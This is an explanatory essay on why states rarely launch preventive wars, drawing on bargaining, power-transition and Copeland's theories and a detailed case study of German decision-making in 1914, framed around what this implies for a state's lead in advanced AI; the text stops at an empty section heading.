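# Why states rarely launch preventive wars, and what that suggests for a lead in AI

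## What a preventive war is, and why its rarity needs explaining

A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop an expected future loss of relative power, when its opponent is not about to attack. The idea is at least as old as the Peloponnesian War of the fifth century BC, which Thucydides blamed on Sparta's fear of growing Athenian power. A state that could win a war this year, and expects to be too weak to win one in ten years, seems to do better by fighting now. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, reasoned that on a strict reading of power politics, a dominant state in decline would be prudent to attack its rising challenger. He also observed that only some shifts in power have ended in war. Britain, for example, let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without a fight.

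Otto von Bismarck, Germany's chancellor from 1871 to 1890, twice faced this choice while his generals pressed him to attack. *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* (Silverstone, 2016) recounts both episodes. France recovered quickly from its defeat by Germany in 1871, and by 1875 its parliament was debating an army bill that Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, expected to add 144,000 soldiers. Moltke expected France to be ready for a war of revenge by 1877, and he estimated that Germany would lose 100,000 more lives by fighting then than by fighting at once. In November 1887 he and his deputy asked for a winter attack on Russia for similar reasons.

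Bismarck accepted that Germany's position was getting worse and did not dispute that its army would win, but he refused to attack because he expected victory to leave Germany with more enemies. In 1875, talk of war alone had led the British prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, to explore an alliance with Russia. Some of this account rests on Bismarck's memoirs, where he had reason to make himself look far-sighted, and in 1875 he had added to the alarm himself by stopping exports of German horses to France. His refusals are not in doubt, though. The war that Moltke expected in 1877 never came, and France and Germany stayed at peace until 1914.

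### Four ways to strike first

Several kinds of attack look similar to the country being attacked. Suppose two countries, Tarvia and Ostrel, share a border. Tarvia has the better army, and its general staff puts its chance of winning a war today at 70 per cent. Ostrel's industry is growing so fast that the staff expects that chance to fall to 40 per cent in five years. Ostrel has no plan to attack and would much rather stay at peace and keep growing. If Tarvia invades now to break Ostrel's army before the balance shifts, it starts a preventive war.

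Suppose instead that Ostrel's bombers stand fuelled on their runways, Tarvia's ministers believe they will take off at dawn, and Tarvia bombs the airfields tonight. This attack is preemptive because Tarvia strikes in the belief that Ostrel is about to attack, not because of what the balance of power will be in five years. In *Striking First*, a RAND Corporation study of attacks made in anticipation of a threat, Mueller and colleagues (2006) found only one war in the previous century that was arguably a clear case of preemption, Israel's attack on its neighbours in 1967.

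Or suppose that Tarvia does not fear Ostrel but wants a coalfield across the border. It invades when half of Ostrel's army is away putting down a rebellion. Mueller and colleagues call this opportunistic aggression, an attack made for gain and timed for a favourable moment.

Finally, Ostrel's rise might depend on a single weapons plant, which Tarvia destroys in one night without going further. This is a preventive strike, which has the same motive as a preventive war but is limited to attacking a capability. In *Preventive War*, a survey of the concept and its causes, Jack Levy argues that even a modest gain in a rival's strength can provoke such a strike if it carries the rival over a military threshold. His clearest example is nuclear weapons. The attacker has to judge whether the raid will work, how the victim will respond and how soon it can rebuild. The raid gains Tarvia little if Ostrel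 can replace the plant within two or three years, and it leads to war anyway if Ostrel responds by invading.

Some writers call an attack on a near threat preemptive and an attack on a distant one preventive. Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, prefers to separate the two by motive, because the motives call for different remedies. When two states would each gain by striking first, both are tempted to attack, and better warning systems can reduce that temptation. When power is shifting, only the declining state is tempted, and better warning systems don't help.

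Preventive war is harder to distinguish from opportunistic war. Mueller and colleagues class Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 as opportunistic, because its purpose was to keep the American fleet from interfering with a planned conquest of Southeast Asia. Levy treats the same attack as a leading case of preventive logic, a gamble by a government that saw its power declining. Both descriptions fit the facts. One way to sort such cases is to ask whether the state would still have wanted to attack if it had expected the balance of power to stay the same. An opportunist would, though perhaps less urgently, while a state with a purely preventive motive would not. Japan in 1941 probably falls somewhere in between, because it wanted an empire and was also running out of oil.

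### Power shifts and closing windows

A power shift is a change in each side's chance of winning a war between them. Tarvia's chance falls by 30 percentage points in five years, which makes it the declining state and Ostrel the rising one, even if Tarvia's army grows every year. The five years are a closing window, meaning a period that is expected to end and in which a state could fight on better terms than it could later.

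Tarvia's figures support attacking now only if it thinks a later war is more likely than not. If Tarvia fights now, it runs a 30 per cent risk of defeat. If it waits and war comes later, the risk is 60 per cent. At even odds of a later war, the overall risk of defeat from waiting is half of 60 per cent, or 30 per cent. That equals the risk of fighting now, but waiting also gives Tarvia an even chance of avoiding war altogether. Because fighting brings losses even without defeat, a later war would have to be more likely still to justify attacking. This is why advocates of preventive war so often insist that war is bound to come. The US Department of Defense wrote this belief into its definition of preventive war, as a war begun in the conviction that conflict is "inevitable" though not imminent.

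The sum also leaves out a reason for Tarvia to attack. A stronger Ostrel might never need to fight, because it could extract one concession after another by threat. Levy counts this loss of bargaining power among a declining state's main fears, along with a later war on worse terms. Ostrel could promise restraint, but Tarvia could not hold it to that promise once the balance had shifted. Theorists call this a commitment problem: a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it.

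Van Evera distinguishes two kinds of window that a declining state can face. A window of opportunity is a fading chance to gain by attacking, and a window of vulnerability is a growing danger of being attacked. The United States had the first kind in 1812, when Napoleon's wars were tying down British forces and an American war against Britain looked more promising than it would later. Japan faced the second kind in 1904, when Russia was becoming more dangerous to it by finishing the trans-Siberian railway, enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur. Israel had both in 1956, because a large sale of Czech arms was about to strengthen Egypt, and Britain and France were briefly willing to fight Egypt at Israel's side.

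The difference affects what a rival could do to keep the peace. A believable promise not to attack would ease a government's fear of vulnerability, but it would not weaken the motive of a government that wants to seize something while it still can. Van Evera's category of opportunity therefore includes some attacks that Mueller and colleagues would call opportunistic.

Windows also differ in length and origin. Some open over decades as economies grow at different rates, others over weeks as armies mobilise or an ally changes sides. Van Evera argues that large windows are uncommon and that governments often exaggerate them. He also argues that a government that wrongly believes its time is running out behaves the same way as one that is right.

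### A motive more than a kind of war

Levy has doubts about the term "preventive war" because it names an event by its cause, and most wars have several causes. If the preventive motive has to be enough to cause a war by itself, Levy can think of no war that qualifies. If the motive only has to be necessary, the term is still misleading when other causes were also necessary, and he gives Israel's 1956 campaign as an example. He prefers to speak of a preventive motivation, which can be weak or strong and can operate alongside other motives. He keeps the familiar term for convenience, and applies it to a strategy or to a war caused mainly by that motivation.

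Levy also defines preventive war narrowly, as a military response to an adverse shift in military power. Other scholars include wars fought to protect a state's prestige or to rescue a collapsing international order. Levy objects that such a broad category makes it harder to tell which of these causes led to a war. His definition also excludes other responses to decline, such as arming, finding allies, acting covertly or reviving the economy. This matters for explaining why preventive wars are rare, because a state that does not attack may still be trying to counter its decline, as Bismarck's Germany did by continuing to arm.

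### Why governments say "preemptive"

Leaders who order preventive attacks seldom describe them that way. One reason is that international law, as Mueller and colleagues explain, accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually not a preventive one, so the choice of word affects how much foreign support an attack loses. Another reason is public opinion at home. Levy cites the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought that Americans would back bold military action only out of great anger or great fright, and that a mere rise in a rival's capability would not frighten them enough. A government can also try to make the other side move first. In 1914, German leaders wanted Russia to mobilise before Germany did.

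The administration of George W. Bush stretched the word "preemption" furthest. Its 2002 National Security Strategy used it for attacks on threats "before they are fully formed", which comes close to describing prevention. The Department of Defense's own dictionary of military terms still reserved "preemptive" for attacks made on "incontrovertible evidence" of an imminent enemy attack. The American and British governments then presented the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preemption, although Iraq was not poised to attack anyone.

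The habit continued in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme and its military called the operation "preemptive", according to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. In March 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, justified an American attack on Iran by citing an "imminent threat". He said that Israel was about to strike Iran, and that Iran would then hit American forces. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) rejects this argument because the United States had planned the first strike jointly with Israel for months, and a state cannot plead self-defence against the response to an attack it is taking part in. President Trump contradicted Rubio's account within hours.

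Some of the blurring between prevention and preemption is in good faith. A danger may be years away even though the last chance to remove it is this month. Israel saw Iraq's Osirak reactor this way in 1981, and American leaders faced something similar over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. The time pressure makes acting feel like preemption, although nobody expects an attack next week. Still, a leader's public justification is weak evidence of motive. Records of what ministers and generals told one another in private are better evidence, where they exist.

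### What counts as rare

Preventive war is rare relative to the opportunities for it, and that rarity needs explaining. Preventive motives are common among the wars that have happened, but when a state was losing ground to a rival and could have attacked, war seldom followed.

The explanation matters for AI because a lead in AI may not last. A leading state that sees its rivals catching up expects to lose its advantage, much as Tarvia does. Its rivals may also see themselves as declining if they expect the leader to turn its AI into lasting military dominance. The worry is sharpest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) work through three scenarios and judge the probability of preventive war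 to be low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. No state has yet held such a monopoly, so the nearest evidence comes from states that were losing an advantage in armies or atomic bombs.

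## Three theories of why a shift in power leads to war

Political scientists have three main accounts of how a shift in power leads to war. In bargaining theory, the declining state attacks because it cannot trust the rising state to settle for a modest share later. In power transition theory, the rising state attacks at about the time it catches up with the leader. In Dale Copeland's account, the attacker is again the declining state, but usually one that still has the strongest army. Because these accounts differ on who starts the war, they also differ on which peaceful states have shown restraint.

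### The deal that both sides should prefer

A war between Tarvia and Ostrel would end in some division of whatever they were fighting over. If they agreed on that division beforehand, both would keep the soldiers, money and cities that the war would destroy. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight despite this waste. He argued that an explanation must show both why a government expected to gain by fighting and what stopped the two sides from finding a deal that would have left both better off.

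Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, which is half of $100 minus the $20 cost. Any split that leaves both with more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31, is better for both than fighting. Theorists call these splits the bargaining range.

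The same reasoning works for states. If Tarvia wins with probability *p* and the whole prize is worth 1, Tarvia's expected value from war is *p* minus its costs, and Ostrel's is 1 − *p* minus its costs. The bargaining range is as wide as the two sides' costs added together, so as long as war has some cost, there is a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon measures costs relative to the stakes, so a war over something minor has high costs even if few people die in it.

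His argument requires three assumptions. Both sides must accept that there is some true probability of victory, even if their estimates differ. Their leaders must not enjoy gambling for its own sake. The stakes must also be divisible. This last assumption looks doubtful for something like a throne, but states can usually add money or other issues to a deal, as the United States did when it bought Alaska from Russia. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that two states could settle even an indivisible prize by drawing lots, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction. However, the loser of the draw might fight anyway.

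Fearon found only two convincing reasons why rational governments would fail to agree on a deal within the bargaining range. One is private information combined with a motive to bluff. If both people in his example are certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders underrated the Japanese army, and Japan could not correct them. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing its war plans would have made it harder for Japan to win.

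The other reason is the commitment problem, which Fearon uses to explain preventive war. A commitment problem can lead to fighting even when the two governments fully agree on who is stronger and fully understand each other's aims.

### Why the rising state cannot buy its rival off

Ostrel does not want Tarvia to attack while Ostrel is still weak, so it could offer Tarvia a generous share now and promise the same share later. Tarvia would get today's share immediately, but it could not count on Ostrel to keep the promise after growing stronger. The most Ostrel can credibly offer is everything in dispute today, plus whatever it will still have reason to concede later. If Tarvia can get more than that by fighting now, it attacks.

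Levy listed both a later war and a loss of bargaining power among a declining state's fears. In Fearon's model, the loss of bargaining power is enough by itself to cause a war. Tarvia faces no later attack, but it goes to war today to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great leverage over a country that relied on oil.

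Tarvia also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, Ostrel would gain no leverage from its new strength, and Tarvia would not need to attack now. But Ostrel knows that when the time came, Tarvia would rather give way than fight at bad odds.

### A worked example

Suppose that Tarvia and Ostrel divide one unit of value today and another tomorrow. If they fight a war today, the winner takes both units. Tarvia would win with probability 0.8 today but only 0.3 tomorrow, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.1.

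If Tarvia fights today, it can expect 80% of two units, or 1.6, minus 0.1 for the losses of war, which leaves 1.5. If it stays at peace, it can get at most the whole unit today. Tomorrow, war would be worth only 0.3 minus 0.1 to Tarvia, or 0.2, so Ostrel will offer it just 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2, so Tarvia fights. Ostrel would gladly promise Tarvia 0.6 tomorrow to prevent the war, but nobody could make Ostrel keep that promise.

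Changing one figure at a time shows what the result depends on.

| Tarvia's chance of winning tomorrow | Cost of war to Tarvia | Value of war today | Value of the best peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | War |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Peace |
| 0.3 or 0.8, equally likely | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.45 | War |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |

If Tarvia's chance falls only to 0.7, Ostrel's concession today more than makes up for the loss tomorrow. If it might fall to 0.3 but would otherwise stay at 0.8, peace is worth between 1.7 (no fall) and 1.2 (a certain fall). War is worth 1.5, so it is the better choice only if the fall is more than 40 per cent likely. A government that is unsure whether its rival will overtake it therefore has a reason to wait, even if the possible loss is large.

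In this example, a small increase in the cost of war does not make peace more likely. It makes war today less attractive to Tarvia, but it makes peace worse by the same amount, because Ostrel knows that war would cost Tarvia more and offers it that much less tomorrow. Cost begins to matter once it exceeds 0.3. A war tomorrow would then be worth nothing to Tarvia, and Ostrel can't push Tarvia's share below zero, so any further cost makes war today less attractive without making peace any worse. At a cost of 0.6, war today and peace are worth the same to Tarvia. At 0.7, war is worth 0.9, less than the one unit that Tarvia can have today under peace.

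The example depends heavily on three assumptions. The first is that Ostrel makes the offers and so keeps everything that peace saves tomorrow. If Tarvia made them instead, and Ostrel also lost 0.1 by fighting, Tarvia could hold out for 0.4 tomorrow. Peace would then be worth 1.4, still slightly too little to prevent war. The second is that Ostrel can concede everything today. If it could hand over only half a unit, because the rest was its own capital city, even the mild fall to 0.7 would lead to war. The third is the floor of zero, which assumes that the worst peace means losing everything in dispute and nothing more. A government that expected its rival to destroy the country would not accept that floor.

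The number of periods matters too. With only two, the most Tarvia can gain today is half of everything at stake. If the divisions instead go on without end, and Tarvia values each at nine-tenths of the one before, the whole series is worth ten units. Even the mild fall from 0.8 to 0.7 then leads to war, because today's division is only one unit of the ten, too little to make up for a permanent loss. Fighting today is worth 7.9 to Tarvia, while a full concession from Ostrel today, followed by Ostrel's terms from tomorrow, is worth about 7.2.

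### How large and how fast the shift has to be

A loss of 0.1 from fighting is tiny compared with ten units, which is partly why Tarvia is so ready to fight in the longer version. Powell assumes instead that war destroys a fixed fraction, *d*, of everything at stake, now and later. He also lets the declining state make the offers, the arrangement most favorable to peace. He finds that, for states that care almost as much about the future as about the present, a permanent shift in power in a single period leads to war when the change in the odds is larger than *d*/(1 − *d*).

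So if war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, a shift of a little over 11 percentage points in the odds of victory is enough. If it would destroy a fifth, the shift has to exceed 25 points. If it would destroy half, the shift would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. In this model, no change in the odds of victory would justify a preventive war between countries that could ruin each other.

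Powell's general condition covers many kinds of bargaining over a stream of benefits:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁ is what the rising state could secure for itself by fighting, M₂ is the same for the declining state, B is the value of everything there is to divide from now on, and δ is the weight both states give to the next period compared with this one. The left side measures how much strength the rising state gains in one period. The right side is the surplus the two states would save by not fighting. The inequality follows because the rising state will never accept less next period than it could then take by force, so the most it can credibly offer the declining state is the rest. When the rest is less than M₂, the declining state fights.

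Powell showed that the same condition accounts for preemptive war. If the side that strikes first has a large advantage, a state that keeps talking gives that advantage to its opponent, which is itself a sudden shift in power. Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. Disputed territory that is also a source of strength is hard to trade, although Powell found that losing it must shift power considerably to cause a war by itself.

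Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength, because this reduces its rivals' incentive to fight and so avoids an attack. Under the old European practice of "compensation", a state that won territory was expected to let its rivals gain something too.

Slow growth can also lead to war, as the political scientist Colin Krainin showed. Powell's condition can miss this if it is applied to one period at a time, because economies rarely shift the balance by 25 points in a year. Suppose that war would destroy a fifth of the stakes and that Ostrel's chance of winning grows by 5 points a year for ten years. No single year's growth comes near the threshold. But Ostrel's chance of winning will end up 50 points higher, and no peaceful arrangement can leave it with less than it could then take by force. If Tarvia cares enough about what happens in ten years,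 peace throughout is worth less to it than war at the start, and it will attack at some point before the shift is over.

This greatly widens the range of dangerous shifts, but it also means the government has to make a harder forecast. Ten-year projections of another country's strength are seldom reliable, and the worked example suggests that doubt about the future strongly favours waiting. Krainin's mechanism should therefore matter most where a long decline looks almost certain.

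Powell also identified a motive for war that does not depend on shifting power. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely, but only by paying for a large army every year. If its total future income were worth ten units and it spent a tenth of that on deterrence, it would spend one unit. A war that cost 0.6 units and was certain to remove the threat would be cheaper. President Eisenhower expressed a similar worry in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state about the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union.

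### When the rival chooses to arm

So far Ostrel has grown stronger without deciding to, as a state can through economic growth, but a state has to decide to start a nuclear programme. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a government can choose to make or not. That choice changes the prediction about when a shift leads to war.

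Suppose Ostrel's rise depends on building a secret weapon, but Tarvia can observe every laboratory. If Ostrel starts work, Tarvia will attack before the weapon is ready. Ostrel knows this, so it does not start. The threat of preventive war has prevented the power shift, and nobody fights. An observer who counted only actual shifts would miss this case.

Now suppose that Tarvia cannot see whether Ostrel is building the weapon. If Ostrel expected to be left alone, it would build, but if it were certain to build, Tarvia would attack. If Tarvia were certain to attack, Ostrel would save its money and not build, and then Tarvia would have no reason to attack. Each state could exploit a fixed policy by the other, so both have to be somewhat unpredictable. With the figures of the worked example, Ostrel builds 40 per cent of the time, the probability at which Tarvia is indifferent between attacking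 and waiting. Tarvia sometimes attacks, and in 60 per cent of those attacks there is no weapon.

Debs and Monteiro concluded from this logic that the more effective a preventive attack would be, the more likely it is to fall on a country that is not arming. In the worked example, if Tarvia's chance of winning today were 0.9 rather than 0.8, it would be ready to attack once it thought the programme more than 17 per cent likely. Ostrel would build less often, and five out of six attacks would hit a country with no programme. Debs and Monteiro applied the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

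Their account is in some tension with Fearon's, in which preventive war requires no uncertainty. The two are compatible if we distinguish between sources of power. A growing population or economy can lead to war even when everyone can see the growth, because the rising state cannot easily stop it. A visible arms programme should provoke an attack only if the builder misjudges its rival's willingness to fight, or has decided that the weapon is worth the risk. Fearon returned to the commitment problem in a 2025 paper on AGI.

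### Power transition theory

A. F. K. Organski developed a different theory in the 1950s. He saw international politics as a hierarchy led by a dominant state, which sets the rules and benefits from them. Other states grow at different rates as they industrialise. Most accept the existing order, but occasionally a large, dissatisfied state catches up with the leader. War is most likely around that point, when the challenger has a real chance of winning but still lacks the status it thinks it deserves. In this theory, a power transition, in which a challenger overtakes the leader, is more dangerous than a wide gap between them.

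Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the idea in *The War Ledger* (1980). They compared pairs of major powers over periods of about twenty years between 1860 and 1975, using national output to measure power. Two states counted as equals if the weaker had at least 80 per cent of the stronger one's output. Among the strongest powers, they found ten observations in which the pair was roughly equal and one state was overtaking the other. Five of these ended in war, while none of the ten observations without an overtaking did.

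The pattern is striking, but the sample is small, one world war can supply several of the pairs, and half of the overtakings passed without war. Dale Copeland recounts in *The Origins of Major War* that Organski and Kugler found Germany had clearly surpassed Britain by 1913, so the world wars came after the challenger had overtaken the leader, contrary to what their model led them to expect. They got a closer fit by comparing whole alliances, and Woosang Kim later found that major wars did occur near equality when each side's strength included that of its allies. But the theory had begun as an account of two leading states, and adding alliances made it harder to distinguish from an ordinary argument about the balance of power.

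Graham Allison popularized a similar idea in *Destined for War* (2017), calling it "Thucydides's Trap". He listed sixteen cases from the past five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and judged that twelve had ended in war. The exceptions included the Cold War and the rivalry between Britain and the United States around 1900.

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, reached almost the opposite result. They found that power transitions were remarkably rare, seldom came from different rates of economic growth, and were mostly peaceful. They also found that no state had been able to arrange the European or international system to suit itself for any extended period at the expense of the other major powers, so the dominant state that the theory assumes did not exist. Transitions were more often the result of wars than the cause. The Second World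 War, for instance, did far more than any gradual overtaking to lift the United States and the Soviet Union above the European powers.

Allison finds war in twelve of sixteen cases, while Lebow and Valentino find mostly peace, largely because they chose their cases differently. Allison counted rivalries in which one power threatened to displace another, whether or not it did so, and a rivalry is easier to recognise as dangerous if it ended in a great war. Lebow and Valentino asked whether power transitions had occurred and what followed. They found that wars between rising and dominant powers were infrequent, and that neither side fought mainly to defend or revise the international order. Allison's ratio is therefore a poor guide to the odds of war between any particular pair of states. Neither count isolates preventive war, since both include wars that the rising state began.

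### Copeland's declining leader

Copeland objects to power transition theory on logical grounds. A rising state has no reason to attack, because if it waits it can fight with better odds and smaller losses. This holds even if it wants prestige, since a quick victory later would bring more of it. Only a state whose strength has peaked has a reason to hurry.

In his own theory, which he calls dynamic differentials theory, Copeland argues that the dominant but declining military power is the most likely to start a major war. He assumes that states act rationally and want security, but can't be sure of one another's future intentions, so a declining state worries about what a stronger neighbour might come to want. Fearon leaves out this uncertainty to show that war can happen without it, and in his account the declining state already knows what the neighbour will ask for.

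Copeland argues that how much military superiority a declining state needs before it attacks depends on the number of great powers. When there are several, it risks fighting most of them at once, so it will attack only if it has a significant military lead over each of the others. When there are only two, it may attack even if it is roughly equal to its rival or weaker, because the rival has no great-power ally. Sparta and Athens were about equal when they went to war, as were Carthage and Rome.

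He also distinguishes three forms of power: military, economic and potential, meaning the resources that a state could later turn into strength. A state can have the best army and still face a deep decline because its rival has more people or land. War becomes more likely the deeper and more inevitable the decline looks. A leader who expects a small decline, or who thinks that reform at home could reverse it, has a much weaker reason to risk war.

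Copeland claims that German leaders began both world wars only after they saw their country declining, and that a declining great power brought on each of seven earlier major wars. His figures for German strength, drawn from work by Kugler and William Domke, are consistent with Germany being the leading military power before both world wars. Germany was almost as strong as Britain, France and Russia combined in 1914, and almost twice as strong as Britain and France combined in 1939–40.

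The evidence is better for showing who starts major wars than how often decline leads to one, because a list of wars leaves out the strong states that saw decline coming and did nothing. Even if a declining leading state started every major war, most such states could still have stayed at peace. Copeland's history of the early Cold War helps a little, because it includes crises that stopped short of fighting. He argues that the state foreseeing decline started those crises too. That would make them near misses, in a theory where decline pushes states to risk war but does not always lead to it.

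### Lebow's question

Copeland, Fearon and Organski all start from the balance of power to explain the decision to fight. Richard Ned Lebow asked whether leaders decide this way. His article *Windows of opportunity* (1984) concluded that states seldom use a temporary military advantage to attack. He wrote it when American strategists were debating a "window of vulnerability", a period in which Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Many of those strategists assumed that a state with such an opening would use it.

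Lebow's earlier book on international crises, *Between Peace and War* (1981), suggests a reason. He found that leaders who brought on a crisis were often responding less to a good military opportunity than to problems such as a weak government at home or a failing position abroad. A government without such problems can let an advantage fade without feeling that it must act, while one in serious trouble may take great risks even when the military odds are poor.

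This can be consistent with bargaining theory. Powell sketched a version in which the shift in power that leads to war is between two factions within a state. The ruling faction is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins than if it makes a deal. It may then prefer war to a settlement that would be better for the country as a whole, because it would have a larger share of a smaller total. The rival faction could promise to look after the ruling faction in return for peace, but it would have no reason to keep that promise after taking power.

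### When states should hold back

Bargaining theory predicts restraint when war would be very destructive, when the expected shift in power is small or doubtful, or when the rising state can concede a lot now. Each reason should leave different evidence. If concessions kept the peace, there should be a record of the rising state making them. If the expected destruction kept the peace, the rising state may have conceded nothing, and ministers in the declining state should have talked about casualties, ruined cities or a long occupation. If doubt about the shift kept the peace, there should be evidence of disagreement over the forecast.

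Fearon also thinks it matters whether the rising state can limit its own strength in a way that others can check. An agreement to inspect a reactor does this, because it addresses the cause of the shift rather than relying on a promise of good behaviour afterwards. Debs and Monteiro would expect such inspections to reduce both secret building and mistaken attacks. They would also expect fear of attack to stop many rivals from ever starting a programme, and these cases are almost impossible to count.

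In power transition theory, peace is most secure while the leader is far ahead, and it can survive the leader being overtaken if the rising state is content with the existing order. The theory is much less helpful in explaining why the leader does not strike while it still can. Duan's *Power transition in process* addresses this gap by arguing that the leader may find it hard to tell which country will become its challenger, especially if the rising state accommodates it early on to avoid making an enemy. By the time the threat is plain, the easiest moment to stop it may have passed. In such cases, the leader refrains from war without deciding to, because it never sees the choice.

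Copeland expects declining states to hold back when they lack a clear military lead in a world of several great powers, or when they think they can recover by other means. Lebow would look first at how secure the leaders felt. The theories differ most over a state that is well ahead, expects to lose its lead within a few years and sees no way to keep it. Power transition theorists would regard those years as fairly safe and expect the danger to come later, as the challenger draws level. Copeland would expect a major war to be most likely during those years.

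## Germany in 1914: a great power that struck

Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August 1914 and on France two days later. It had the strongest army in Europe, and its generals expected to lose that advantage by about 1917. Germany is therefore an obvious test of Copeland's claim that leading states in decline start major wars. Historians also know more about German thinking in 1914 than about the thinking behind most decisions for war, because a century of argument over who was to blame has led to the publication of many private papers.

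### What the general staff feared

France and Russia had been allies since 1894, so Germany expected to fight both at once, on opposite frontiers. Under what is usually called the Schlieffen Plan, the general staff intended to send most of the army through Belgium into France, win there in about six weeks, and then move the troops east by rail. A small force would guard the eastern border until then. Russian soldiers had to travel long distances on a sparse railway network, and the plan relied on their army being slow to assemble as a result.

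By 1914 Russia was enlarging its army and building railways through Russian Poland towards the German border. Jack Snyder, a political scientist at Columbia University, wrote in *Five lessons for China about 'peaceful rise' from 1914* (Good Authority, 2014) that Russian military power was about to grow by 40 per cent in three years.

The chief of the general staff in 1914 was Helmuth von Moltke the younger, a nephew of the Moltke who had pressed Bismarck to attack. Fritz Fischer's *War of Illusions* (1969 in German) summarises a memorandum that Moltke wrote that year. Moltke expected Russia to raise four or five new army corps and to finish modernising its equipment by about 1917. After that, he thought, Russia could cross the frontier at a moment's notice, perhaps without declaring war. France had lengthened military service to three years, which gave it another corps. Moltke also counted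 Romania as lost to the other side, which would tie Austria-Hungary down in the Balkans and keep it from attacking Russia. The thirteen divisions that Germany meant to leave in the east would then face the whole Russian army.

If the Russians broke through those divisions before France had fallen, the plan would fail. Levy points out that German generals were confident they could beat Russia alone for years to come, and doubted only that they could still win on two fronts by 1917. Germany's window was therefore closing partly because of the plan it had chosen. Van Evera (1984) found that German officers believed strongly in attack, and he quotes Moltke's principle that "the offensive is the best defense". Snyder thinks each continental power would have done better to stand on the defensive. If Germany had planned to do so, it would have had less reason to fear a faster Russian army.

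### What German leaders said in private

On Sunday 8 December 1912, during the First Balkan War, Kaiser Wilhelm II summoned Moltke and three admirals to his palace. He had just learned that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it. Admiral Georg von Müller wrote in his diary, in an entry translated as *The "War Council" (December 1912)*, that Moltke said he considered war inevitable and added "the sooner, the better". Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted to postpone it for a year and a half for the navy's sake. Moltke answered that the navy would not be ready even then, while the army's position would get worse because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster.

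Müller's entry is good evidence of what Moltke wanted, but not that the government decided on war at this meeting, a year and a half before June 1914. Müller, who was there and dated his entry the same day, thought the meeting had "almost no results". He noted that Moltke had not gone on to propose an ultimatum that would start a war and put the blame on Russia or France. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was not at the meeting, and during the Balkan wars he urged Austria-Hungary to be moderate.

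By the spring of 1914 Moltke was more explicit, telling Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, "We must wage a preventive war" while Germany still had a reasonable chance of winning. Konrad Jarausch, in *The Illusion of Limited War* (2012), an article first published in 1969, traces the remark to a manuscript of political essays among Jagow's papers. The exact words are uncertain, because Jagow was looking back on the conversation and had a reason to show that the pressure for war had come from a general. The substance is easier to believe, because it matches what Moltke told Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, that May. According to Fischer, Moltke said that waiting reduced their chances and that Germany could not compete with Russia in numbers. He also complained that "our people" were still hoping for a British promise to stay out. Fischer takes "our people"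 to mean Bethmann and his diplomats, so the civilians had evidently not yet agreed to a war.

Bethmann's statements are evidence both for and against a preventive motive. On 4 June 1914 he told the Bavarian envoy in Berlin that Russia was becoming more dangerous, but he rejected a preventive strike because it "would topple several thrones". The envoy reported this the same day, so his report is one of the most reliable records of Bethmann's views before the crisis.

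A month later, after a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne at Sarajevo, Bethmann spoke differently to his assistant Kurt Riezler. Two new general staff studies, one on Russia's railways and one on its growing power, had just reached the foreign ministry. According to Riezler's diary for 7 and 8 July, Bethmann said that Germany's position would be untenable once Russia completed its railways in Poland, and that "the future belongs to Russia". He also said that an attack on Serbia could lead to a world war. These entries are central to the debate, but historians dispute how far to trust them. The pages for July 1914 survive as loose sheets, unlike the bound notebooks for later periods, and Riezler may have reworked them. Even so, the fear of Russia in them matches what Bethmann told the envoy in June.

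In February 1918, when he was out of office, Bethmann told the liberal politician Conrad Haussmann that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", according to Haussmann's note of the conversation. He said he had feared a later attack, and that the generals had told him Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time. Bethmann gained little by admitting this, although he did gain by citing the generals. In a 1919 letter to Jagow, he again conceded that the war bordered on a preventive one, but denied that Germany had encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia.

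### The argument over Germany's intentions

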